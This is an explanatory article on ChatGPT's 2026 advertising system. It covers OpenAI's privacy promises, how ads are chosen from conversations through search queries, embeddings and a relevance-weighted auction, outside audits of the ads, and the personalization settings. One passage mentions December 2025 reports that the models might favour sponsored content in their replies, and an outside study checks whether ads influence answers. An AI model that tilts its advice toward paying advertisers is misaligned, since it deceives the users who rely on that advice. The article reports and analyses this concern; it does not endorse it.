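# How ChatGPT chooses ads from conversations, and what OpenAI promises about privacy

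## What OpenAI announced and what it promised

OpenAI, an American company, makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies in ordinary language to whatever people type. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's post *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* of 21 October 2026. OpenAI began showing ads to some users in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by October it offered ads in 89 countries. To choose an ad, OpenAI's software compares what a person is discussing with what advertisers have to offer. Because this matching happens inside OpenAI, advertisers don't need to see the discussion, and OpenAI has promised that they won't.

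Campaigners had expected ads to come to chatbots. In October 2024, Google announced ads in its AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries in its search results. A month later, in *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), Privacy International considered whether advertising would spread to chatbots next.

### Contextual and behavioural advertising

Advertisers can target ads in two ways. Contextual advertising is based on what a person is viewing, and doesn't need a record of their past activity. For example, a maker of running shoes might buy space beside an article about marathons, where any reader may see its ad. Behavioural advertising is based on a record of the person's activity, such as the pages they visited, the things they bought and the ads they clicked, so a runner might see the shoe ad even on a page about mortgages.

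ChatGPT's ad system can use both contextual and behavioural targeting. Contextual targeting chooses an ad based on what the user is discussing in the current chat, along with basic facts such as language and general location. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, if the ad personalization setting is on, the system may also use past chats, the user's earlier responses to ads, and memory, meaning the facts and preferences that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations. OpenAI's European privacy policy makes a similar distinction. According to a table in *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), "generic" ads use the context of the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, while personalized ads can also use account data and earlier chats.

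The old distinction between contextual and behavioural advertising fits chatbots rather badly. A reader who opens an article on marathons discloses very little, because the publisher wrote the context, whereas a chatbot user writes much of it. Someone who wants a cheap hotel in Leeds might type three or four words into a search engine, but tell a chatbot that the trip is for a sister's funeral, that they lost a job in the spring and can spend £60 a night, and that they need a ground-floor room because of a bad hip. The current conversation then contains details of a bereavement, a money problem and a disability, without any record of past behaviour, whether or not an ad system uses them.

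In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI tells marketers that people no longer enter "a few keywords" but explain their goals, priorities and constraints. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026), the technology writer John Battelle describes people pouring "hopes, fears, intimacies, questions, and personal narratives" into chatbots, and argues that the business model behind Facebook is now exploiting that material. OpenAI and Battelle have opposite interests but give much the same account of what people type, though neither offers a measurement.

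### The January principles and the February test

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI published *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, under the name of Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. The post announced the US launch of ChatGPT Go, a subscription at $8 a month. OpenAI had first tried the plan in India in August 2025 (Willison, 2026). The post also said that ad tests would start within weeks on Go and the free version. OpenAI's stated reason was that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted more varied revenue before a possible stock market listing.

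Simo set out five principles. "Mission alignment" means that advertising should help make AI more accessible. "Answer independence" means that ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. "Conversation privacy" and "choice and control" deal with users' data. Under the fifth, "long-term value", OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

The test began on 9 February, and OpenAI described it in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. It was for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's announcement on X, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI begins ad testing in the US* (2026), it started with only "a subset" of them. The ads appeared below ChatGPT's answer, labelled "sponsored" and visually separated from it. In OpenAI's example, somebody researching recipes might see an ad for meal kits or grocery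 delivery.

Subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education see no ads. OpenAI's September announcement named only Plus, Pro and Enterprise as ad-free, according to a comparison of later announcements in Rijo's *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries* (2026), but OpenAI's help page has kept the longer list. In February, only a small percentage of nearly one billion users paid for the premium plans, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), so most users did not have an ad-free plan. A person on the Free plan can also turn ads off without paying, but gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation.

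OpenAI changed its description of how it matches ads to users between the two posts. In January, it described showing a relevant product or service "based on your current conversation". In February, it listed the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. The January post did mention personalization that users could turn off, which might have suggested that OpenAI would use more than the current chat, but it did not say that this would include past chats.

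### Six promises about privacy

The two posts contain six promises that bear on privacy. OpenAI did not number them itself.

1. Conversations stay private from advertisers. In OpenAI's words, "we keep your conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers". In February the company added that advertisers have no access to chat history, memories or personal details. This is a promise about who outside OpenAI can read a chat. It leaves open what an advertiser might infer about a person who clicks an ad and arrives at its website. The help page also notes an exception: a user can choose to message an advertiser through an ad, and the advertiser then sees those messages.

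2. Data is not for sale. "We never sell your data to advertisers", the January post reads. OpenAI defined neither "sell" nor "data" there. A company can pass information to a business partner without charging for it, and it can collect information that advertisers already hold. A ban on selling, read literally, stops neither. In later posts OpenAI has sometimes dropped the last two words and written that it will "never sell customer data", which is a wider commitment if one takes it at face value.

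3. Advertisers get only totals. They receive "aggregate information about how their ads perform", for example the number of views or clicks. OpenAI did not say how many people must stand behind a total before an advertiser may see it, and views and clicks were only examples. By May, in OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), the company was also offering measurement of purchases, leads and sign-ups, still in aggregate form. It has held back on one thing that would have strained the promise. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reported on 26 November that OpenAI had no plans for advertising reports at the level of individual prompts, the messages that users type.

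4. No ads near sensitive topics or for under-18s. Ads are "not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics", and OpenAI gave health, mental health and politics as examples. Both halves of this promise came with the words "during our test", and OpenAI did not explain how close "near" is. The help page now has "personal health" where the posts had "health", which may be narrower. Nor did OpenAI say in either post whether a sensitive chat could influence an ad in a later, harmless one. The age rule covers accounts whose owner reports being under 18 or whose owner OpenAI predicts is under 18. It therefore depends on honest users or a good prediction. By May, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, advertisers in the United States could reach logged-out users too. A logged-out visitor has no account to which OpenAI could attach an age, and for these visitors OpenAI undertakes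 only that the ads will suit all audiences.

5. Users control personalization. "You control how your data is used", OpenAI wrote, and it named two powers: turning personalization off, and clearing the data used for ads. Those powers are smaller than the sentence that introduces them. With personalization off, the ads continue and OpenAI still picks them from the current chat. To avoid that, a user has to leave ads behind altogether, by paying for a higher plan, by accepting the limits of the free version without ads, or by using a Temporary Chat, where OpenAI shows none.

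6. There will be guardrails against narrow targeting. The February post mentions "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" in a sentence about how the advertising programme would develop over time, so this is closer to a statement of intent than to a rule. Targeting is narrow when an ad is aimed at very few people, perhaps so few that the advertiser could tell who they are. OpenAI gave no minimum audience size and did not describe the guardrails. The missing number matters more now than it did in February, since by August advertisers could aim ads by location and at lists of people they had uploaded themselves.

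OpenAI says openly that it uses conversations to choose ads, and none of the six promises rules this out. An illustration in the February post explains that OpenAI matches topics to ads without sharing the topics with advertisers, so the company can analyse a chat closely and still keep promises 1, 2 and 3. Users get privacy from advertisers, but a user who hears "your conversations stay private" might reasonably expect more, and at least one news outlet seems to have done so. On the day of the January announcement, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT confirms ads are coming to the AI chatbot* reported a claim by OpenAI that subscribers' conversations "won't be used to target advertising". OpenAI's published principles contain no such commitment, and the same post describes ads chosen based on the current conversation.

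Answer independence is separate from privacy, although OpenAI usually states the two together. A chatbot could keep every conversation secret and still recommend whichever hotel had paid the most, or it could give fair advice and pass the transcript to the hotel. In a post on X, Simo called answer independence the most important of the principles. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) connects that emphasis with reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content in their replies. OpenAI says on its help page that the ads run on systems separate from the chat model, and that ChatGPT cannot by default see the ad below its own answer. If that is right, the separation protects the advice, but it does not limit how much of a conversation the ad system reads.

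### From one country to 89

OpenAI often announced ads in a market weeks before they appeared there, so the dates in its posts can differ from the dates when people first saw ads.

- 16 January 2026: OpenAI publishes its advertising principles.
- 9 February: The test begins in the United States.
- 26 March: OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The rollout starts on 16 April, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, or on 17 April in Australia, the date in AdNews' *ChatGPT ads start in Australia today*.
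- 5 May: OpenAI opens a trial version of Ads Manager, a self-service site where American businesses can buy ads without going through its sales staff or an agency.
- 7 May: OpenAI names five more countries. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 32 ChatGPT ad markets in 5 days*, dates the start to 6 June in the United Kingdom, 22 June in Japan and South Korea, and 17 August in Brazil and Mexico. An update by OpenAI on 11 August already lists all five as launched.
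- 24 August: Ads begin in 31 European countries, at first without personalization in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. India follows on about 29 August.
- 31 August: OpenAI extends self-service buying to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and reports in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ad sales are running at $1 billion a year.
- 23 September: Seven more Asian markets, among them Indonesia, Singapore and Taiwan, bring the total above 60 countries, by the count in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*.
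- 5 October: OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, so ads no longer sit only below an answer.
- 21 October: OpenAI adds 26 countries, which makes 89, and says that more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns.

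## Choosing an ad from the current conversation

OpenAI usually illustrates ChatGPT ads with food. A picture in its February post shows ChatGPT giving tips for a potluck. Below the tips is a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit from a shop named Heirloom Groceries, with the kit's price and cooking time. In October, OpenAI used a very similar shop to illustrate its picture ads.

Suppose the conversation starts with a user asking what to bring to a potluck for twelve people. ChatGPT suggests a salad, a pasta bake or enchiladas. The user picks "the last one", adds that there is only half an hour to cook, and then mentions that two guests are vegetarian. The user has now described a fairly specific shopping need without typing the word "enchilada".

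OpenAI has described what happens next in two places. Its help pages list what the ad system takes into account and name the type of auction. An engineering post of 21 October 2026, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, covers the inner workings. The post appears in the company's own listing, OpenAI's *Engineering*, and Targeted News Service credits it to Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, of OpenAI's technical staff. A day after the post, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised the design, including several steps that the help pages leave out. Some gaps remain that can only be filled by inference.

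| Step | What OpenAI documents on its help pages | What comes from press accounts of its design | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Rules on plan, country, age and topic | Further checks on each ad | When the system screens the chat |
| Reading the chat | Use of "context and intent" | Written queries, embeddings, a language model | What the queries look like |
| Matching | Use of context hints, ad text and landing page | A search index that proposes ads | How much each signal counts |
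| Auction | A relevance-weighted second-price auction | A separate tool that sets placement and price | The formula |
| Display | A labelled ad below the answer | A last check, and an introduction by another model | Whether selection runs alongside the answer |

### Which chats can carry an ad

The potluck chat is an easy case, as long as the user meets OpenAI's rules on plan, country and age. OpenAI predicts age with a model whose inputs include the stated age, how long the account has existed, usual times of use and "the general topics a person discusses". What people type can therefore affect whether they see ads at all, before the ad system considers any product.

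Besides its rule against ads near sensitive topics, OpenAI has a policy of placing ads only near chats that are safe and appropriate, according to its advertiser guide. Qualifying advertisers can also exclude more chats with "negative phrases", according to the guide. A grocer might use these to keep ads for its enchilada kit away from a chat about food poisoning.

OpenAI's guide does not explain at what stage this screening happens. EconoTimes describes a final check that can suppress an ad the system deems inappropriate. Screening earlier would save work, and Microsoft has built an early screen for a similar product. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for putting ads into conversations with an assistant, where an "opportunity gate" determines whether an ad belongs in a chat before the system searches for ads.

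The Microsoft team trained the gate to be cautious. The model earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for withholding a suitable ad, and loses 2 for showing an unsuitable one. If the chance that an ad is suitable is *p*, showing it earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, and withholding it earns (1 − *p*) − *p*. Showing the ad is better only when *p* is above 0.6. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 0.5. OpenAI may weigh the two mistakes differently.

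### Turning the chat into a search

Datta and Gopalratnam open their post by saying that traditional ad systems are "built to respond to discrete units of user intent", such as a single search. In a chat, the intent builds up over several messages, and an ordinary search engine could do little with a phrase like "the last one".

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Meat-free dinner for a crowd" and "family-size bean enchiladas" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close. The software then looks for ads with similar embeddings in an approximate-neighbour index, a kind of database that finds close matches quickly. It doesn't compare the chat with every ad, so it sometimes misses a good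 match.

A language model that OpenAI has trained further for the job also interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls it a custom "orchestrator" that interprets intent over several turns and runs auctions. EconoTimes reports that a separate tool determines placement and price in the auctions. Both accounts can be true if the model calls the auction as a tool. Microsoft's orchestrator works roughly this way, with tools for finding, ranking and sometimes pricing ads, but for OpenAI this is an inference.

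In November Southern reported that OpenAI's own system writes the queries used to match ads to ChatGPT conversations, and that advertisers cannot see these queries. For the potluck chat they might be "vegetarian enchilada kit" and "30-minute party food for 12", though those are guesses. Zuo and colleagues give a worked example from Microsoft's system. A user asks for a beach holiday at Christmas, warmer than 28°C, with a direct flight from Heathrow of at most 12 hours, then rules out the Caribbean after the assistant suggests it. The orchestrator keeps the earlier conditions and writes three queries, one of which is "Indian Ocean beach holidays Christmas direct from London". It leaves out "luxury" because only the assistant had mentioned it. When the search returns several holiday pages and one place to stay in inland Britain, the orchestrator drops the British listing and the near-duplicates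 and keeps three ads.

Such a query is a short description of what a person wants, and writing one could remove private details. A request for a cheap ground-floor hotel room in Leeds for a relative's funeral might become "accessible hotel Leeds under £60", which leaves out the funeral. But OpenAI's software has to process the mention of the funeral to leave it out. OpenAI lets users view the topics it has used for ads, and its FAQ for them mentions "signals" and "topics" but not written queries.

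The current conversation includes ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages. In the potluck chat, for example, ChatGPT brought up enchiladas. When ad personalization is on, OpenAI says it may use "your current chat thread, including personalized model responses." If ChatGPT remembers that the user avoids gluten and therefore suggests corn tortillas, a fact from memory has entered the current chat. An ad for corn tortillas would then look purely contextual to anyone who saw only this conversation.

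### What the advertiser supplies

Heirloom Groceries starts its side of the match in Ads Manager, where advertisers put their ads into ad groups. They can give each group context hints, which are plain-language descriptions of conversations where its ads would be relevant. A hint for the enchilada kit might read "people planning an easy meal for a group, including vegetarian guests". OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* recommends descriptive phrases over single words, and tells advertisers to make separate groups for meaningfully different products or audiences.

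Context hints are looser than the keywords that advertisers buy on a search engine. An advertiser that buys the exact keyword "enchilada kit" can largely limit its ad to searches for that phrase. OpenAI doesn't promise that control with context hints. A hint guides the matching, but the ad may still appear in unrelated chats or miss some that the hint describes. An advertiser can therefore infer less from a click. If a hint described recently divorced people, most of those who clicked might be recently divorced, but the advertiser couldn't be sure about any one of them.

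The system also uses the ad's title and text, the page it links to, and the advertiser's targeting selections. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* says that clear, specific text about a product's practical benefits is more likely to be relevant to users. "Feeds six in 25 minutes, no meat" would presumably do better than "Taste the tradition". OpenAI has not said how much each signal counts, so advertisers have to find out by trying different ads.

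OpenAI has automated part of this work too. Zoheb Hajiyani, a member of its product team, told a webinar that a new advertiser could build a campaign in less than 60 seconds, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation with redesigned onboarding experience*. The advertiser enters its web address, and OpenAI's model analyses its products and likely customers and suggests which "user journeys" in ChatGPT would suit it. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), OpenAI can now also alter a finished ad's headlines, resize its images, adjust its links and translate its text to make it more relevant. OpenAI's models can therefore help write the ad, as well as describe the chat and match the two.

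### The auction

In February, OpenAI told users that if several advertisers matched, it would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat". It didn't mention money in that sentence. A day after the launch, *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quoted this sentence alongside a passage in which OpenAI kept the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models". Battelle suggested that the passage left a large loophole.

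In May, OpenAI began letting advertisers bid by the click. It now tells users in its FAQ that both relevance and advertisers' bids help decide which ad comes first. It describes the system to advertisers as "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a starting bid of at most $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI may have taken bids into account from the start, but in February it told users only about relevance.

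In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what the runner-up bid. A relevance-weighted auction first adjusts the bids for how well each ad fits. OpenAI has not published its formula. A simple version, which may differ from the real one, would be:

- score = bid × relevance
- winner's price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

As an illustration, suppose two advertisers compete for the potluck chat. A is a general grocery delivery service, and B sells the enchilada kit.

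| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

B wins, although A bid more. B pays about $2.22 for a click (2.0 ÷ 0.9), the lowest bid that would have matched A's score. Without the weighting, A would have won and paid $3.

Weighting bids by relevance gives users only limited protection. If A raised its bid to $7, its score would be 2.8, and it would win with an ad less than half as relevant as B's. A would then pay 2.7 ÷ 0.4, or $6.75. Under the rule OpenAI described in February, B would have come first whatever A bid. A minimum relevance level could exclude very poor matches regardless of bid, and EconoTimes mentions a separate relevance check but doesn't give the threshold.

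In this formula, the conversation affects the result only through the relevance numbers, but it can change them a great deal. Suppose another user is planning a family's weekly shop, and A's relevance is 0.8 while B's is 0.3. With the original bids, A scores 4.0 against B's 0.9, and pays 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about $1.13. The relevance numbers OpenAI's software assigns therefore affect both which ad appears and how much OpenAI earns from it. Advertisers see the effect only in their average cost per click.

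The real auction must be more complicated. OpenAI says that it selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", and an outcome is presumably a click or a purchase. Advertisers can also choose to pay for views instead of clicks, so the system has to compare the two kinds of bid. The usual way is to multiply the bid per click by the chance of a click. If 1.3% of people click, a bid of $4 per click is worth about $52 per thousand views. Bid multipliers can also change an advertiser's bid for people on its customer lists. EconoTimes reports that the system manages how quickly each campaign spends its budget, so the same potluck chat could bring a different ad an hour later.

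OpenAI has also begun testing ad units that several advertisers share, again sold by second-price auction, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. In The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, three people familiar with the deals said that advertisers were placing bids through those two companies' software while OpenAI's ad system kept control. That control matters for privacy because, in much automated ad trading, an exchange sends bidders a description of the page and the visitor to help them decide how much to bid. If OpenAI sent bidders similar descriptions of chats, that would be hard to reconcile with its promise to keep conversations private from advertisers.

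### How the ad appears

If B wins, its enchilada kit appears below ChatGPT's tips with the advertiser's name and logo, a title, short text, an image and a link. According to EconoTimes, a different model writes a neutral introduction for each placement. Users can open the ad's menu to hide it, report it or find out why it appeared. They can also choose "Ask ChatGPT", which passes the ad to the chatbot. When a user clicks the ad, a token in the link helps OpenAI connect the visit with the ad.

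According to EconoTimes, the ad services run separately from the chat model, so a slow ad doesn't delay ChatGPT's answer, and the system drops an ad that arrives too late to display. This suggests that the software looks for an ad while ChatGPT is still writing. If so, it may have to choose one before the newest answer is complete, based on the user's messages and ChatGPT's earlier replies.

### What outside tests have found

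SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking how websites rank in search engines, put 50,006 commercial prompts from 20 subject areas to ChatGPT in the United States and recorded the sources it cited and any ad that appeared. According to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*, ads appeared on 25.94% of the prompts. SE Ranking had earlier found a rate of 29.45% for AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google's search engine. Because every prompt was commercial, the ChatGPT figure doesn't measure how often ads appear in ChatGPT conversations generally.

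SE Ranking then used software to compare the meaning of each ad with that of its prompt, and judged 14.35% of the ads to be effectively unrelated. The share was only 2.6% in Pets, but more than half in both Relationships and News & Politics. A prompt about dating apps brought up an ad for a clothing and lifestyle retailer, and a prompt about newspaper subscriptions brought up an ad for an electricity provider.

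Such mismatches could have several causes. Context hints are loose, and a high bid can make up for low relevance. Some subjects may also have few suitable advertisers, so one with broad hints or a large budget could win the placement instead. SE Ranking counted 1,159 advertisers, but according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, one financial comparison service, BestMoney, accounted for 13.56% of all the ads. A shortage of suitable advertisers would explain why Pets, a subject with many shops and products, did so much better than Relationships.

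Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* suggests that when a conversation has no commercial content, a chatbot can instead choose ads using data that advertisers supply about people's behaviour elsewhere, as social networks do. This plausibly explains how ads might spread to casual chats. It is less convincing for SE Ranking's results, since a person who asks about newspaper subscriptions is already shopping.

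SE Ranking's study also offers some evidence on whether ads influence answers. Only 3.63% of the advertisers were also among the sources in the answer above their ad, compared with 11.53% in AI Mode, and ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of the answers. These low figures are consistent with OpenAI's claim that separate systems produce ads and answers, but ruling out influence would also require knowing how often ChatGPT mentions the same brands when they aren't advertising. Ads also appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, though a commercial question about healthcare doesn't necessarily concern the user's own health.

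SE Ranking also bought 48 ads of its own, in eight ad groups, and ran them for two weeks across the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They received more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks, a click rate of 1.30%, but very few sign-ups. The company suspected that the professionals it wanted to reach mostly pay for plans without ads. Two of the 48 ads received around half of all the views, and some barely ran. SE Ranking could only guess at the cause of this imbalance because, as a buyer, it could see its totals but not the conversations behind them.

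WIRED ran a smaller test, with 500 questions. If about 26% of ChatGPT's answers carry ads, a random sample of that size would measure the share to within about four percentage points. But if the questions were spread evenly over SE Ranking's 20 subject areas, each area would have only six or seven ads, too few to compare how well ChatGPT matches ads in different subjects.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an academic study published by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa on 5 August 2026, examined who sees the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts to generate more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That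 is roughly one ad for every 35 conversations, far below SE Ranking's rate. The researchers recorded what they called the "first phase" of ChatGPT ads, and the two teams used different prompts, so the difference in rates doesn't measure growth.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, the odds would fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% of their starting value. If the starting rate were one ad in 35 conversations, it would drop to about one in 95. This estimate could be well off because 0.98 is a rounded figure, and it assumes that the effect is the same at every income. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

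They could not explain the income pattern. It might come from advertisers' targeting, differences between the conversations that the accounts generated, or the value that advertisers place on different audiences. In October, three of the four researchers published *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), which also examines who sees the ads.

### Whether past chats leave a trace

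It is hard to tell from outside whether past chats and memory influence the ads. Buchodi recorded the data passing between ChatGPT and a single account, and found six ads on six topics. This variety suggests that the current chat matters a good deal, since some subject might have recurred if the account's history had dominated the choice. But six ads are very few, and history could still have influenced which of several suitable advertisers ChatGPT chose each time. In the potluck chat, for example, a user who has bought cheap meal kits and a user who prefers expensive ones might both see a food ad, but from different advertisers.

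SE Ranking's mismatched ads are also inconclusive. An electricity ad beside a question about newspapers could reflect an earlier chat about energy bills, a broad context hint or a high bid. The large differences between subjects are some evidence against history as the main cause, since an account keeps its history when the subject changes from Pets to Relationships. But history might matter most when few ads suit the current subject.

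The difference in ads by income doesn't establish that ChatGPT used past chats to choose them. The researchers modelled the accounts on neighbourhoods, and OpenAI counts general location as basic context, which it can use even with personalization off. An advertiser that targeted certain areas could therefore create a difference by income even if ChatGPT used no past chats.

A direct test of whether past chats affect ads would use pairs of accounts in the same place and give one account in each pair a history, such as a month of chats about learning to cook. Both accounts would then ask the same questions at the same time, first with personalization on and then with it off. The experimenters would also need pairs with identical histories, because auctions and budgets can change the ads from one minute to the next. If ads differed more often within the pairs with different histories than within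 the identical pairs, and the gap disappeared with personalization off, past chats would be the likely cause.

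## Past chats and memory: the personalization setting

According to OpenAI's documents, ChatGPT can use past chats to choose ads when ad personalization is on, though outside tests have not yet shown that past chats influence the ads. It can also use memory and the user's responses to earlier ads. OpenAI calls this material "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience" and doesn't explain how it selects them. In February, OpenAI used broader wording and said that ads would reflect a person's chats and "any context ChatGPT uses to respond to you", as quoted in gu-log's blog post *You Know That Friend Who Buys You Dinner* (2026).

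According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that a user writes for ChatGPT), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. On its help page about ads, OpenAI mentions only "past chats and memory", so someone who has connected Gmail can't tell whether ChatGPT could use a fact from an email to choose an ad. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) doesn't settle the question, because the 18 May version counts data from connected services as user content and lists ad personalization among the uses of personal data without excluding emails or files.

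Users also never asked ChatGPT to save much of what it remembers. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 real memory entries from ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had initiated most of them and that they often contained personal or psychological information. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a later audit of commercial assistants, focused on whether they store sensitive details without an explicit request. These studies looked at what assistants remember, and OpenAI may well use only a small part of it for ads.

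### Who has to opt out, and who has to opt in

OpenAI does not appear to have asked American users before it began personalizing their ads. In January OpenAI wrote that users "can turn off personalization if you want", which implies that it was on by default. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, published in the week of the launch, likewise described a choice to opt out. gu-log says directly that the setting was on by default, citing The Register and OpenAI's help centre. OpenAI's picture of the settings shows both relevant switches on, although it could show one user's choices.

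The American default seems to have stayed the same. In the October version of its help page, OpenAI still tells users that they can turn personalization off at any time, and it doesn't mention asking them first. But OpenAI has not used this default everywhere. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on 31 August, describes a version in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalized ads begin. Anyone who declines gets ads based on the current topic, general location and device type. The article does not name a region, but it may be describing Europe, since it came out a week after ads began there and the signals match those in OpenAI's European policy. At first, OpenAI offered no personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

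Brazil got personalization early. On 6 August, Teixeira (2026) reported in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* that ChatGPT was using people's chat history to personalize ads there. This could happen whether personalization is on or off by default, so a user who wants to know how it is set in a particular country has to check the settings.

### What each control does

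Free and Go users in countries that have ads, or will soon have them, can find the controls under "Ad Controls" in ChatGPT's settings. When a user turns off the main switch, "Personalize ads", OpenAI stops using other chats, ad history and topics to choose ads, but it still uses the current chat. In February, the label beside the switch included a warning that the ads "may not be as relevant to you", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*.

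A separate, narrower switch, "Past chats and memory", controls whether ChatGPT uses earlier conversations and remembered facts to select ads. When it is off, ad history and topics can still affect ad selection, and ChatGPT can still use memory for its answers. A Search Engine Roundtable writer who had disabled memory for the whole account found the switch greyed out.

| Setting | Current chat, general location, language | Ad history and topics | Past chats and memory |
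|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only "Past chats and memory" off | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Personalize ads" off | Yes | No | No |
| Temporary Chat or the ad-free option | No ads | No ads | No ads |

Users can also see part of the profile behind their ads. The History page lists the ads they have viewed, and in OpenAI's February illustration it shows the brand and the time. Next to it is the Topics page, which OpenAI called Interests in February, when it told users that the page would fill up "as you interact and give feedback on ads". Search Engine Land described the contents as inferred preferences. OpenAI now says more loosely that the page shows "the topics used to make ads more relevant", which could include topics taken from chats as well as from clicks. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, which tracks changes to the policy, reports that a September revision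 made explicit that OpenAI collects the ad history and interests of Free and Go users.

Viewing, clicking, hiding or reporting an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory, but asking ChatGPT about the ad can. If a user shares an ad and asks whether the product is any good, that conversation counts as a past chat like any other, and ChatGPT may refer to it in later chats.

The button for deleting ads data clears both History and Topics. OpenAI stops using the data for ads when the user deletes it, but may keep it on its servers for up to 30 days. The button does not delete chats, and if the user leaves both switches on, ChatGPT can still use past chats and memory to choose new ads.

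Removing a fact from memory takes more work because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. Deleting a chat may leave the memory in place, so the user has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains the fact. The "Don't mention this again" option tells ChatGPT to bring the subject up less but deletes nothing. OpenAI does not explain whether its ad system also follows that instruction. If it doesn't, a user could still get ads based on a subject that ChatGPT has stopped mentioning.

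Temporary Chat shows no ads. It also doesn't create or update memories, so the conversation isn't used to choose later ads. It can still use existing memories in its answers unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and loses these protections.

The last control turns off all ads on the free plan. The user opens the ad controls, selects "Change plan to go ad-free", then "Reduce message limits", and confirms. The user then has lower message limits, loses image generation, and may also lose deep research, a feature for longer investigations. When the user reaches a limit, a banner may offer to turn ads back on, which takes fewer steps than turning them off. Go subscribers can't use this option. To avoid ads, they must either switch to the free plan and use its reduced ad-free version, or pay for Plus or Pro.

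### A divorce last week and a flat today

Suppose a user discussed a divorce with ChatGPT last week. The house has to be sold, money is short, and the children will stay every other week. An ad for a mediation service appeared, and the user clicked on it. (OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics do not include divorce.) Today, in a new chat, the user asks for help finding a two-bedroom flat near a primary school.

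With both switches on, last week's conversation may affect today's ad, possibly without any visible sign. Suppose again that an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. To use invented numbers, a removal firm bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 and scores 2.4. A furniture shop bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and scores 2.0, so the removal firm wins. If the system takes the divorce into account, it might raise the shop's relevance to 0.7, because a parent setting up a second home needs a second set of beds. The shop then scores 2.8 and wins. The user would see an ordinary ad for beds that seemed to come from the question about flats. The "About this ad" option is meant to explain why an ad appeared, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it will list every signal.

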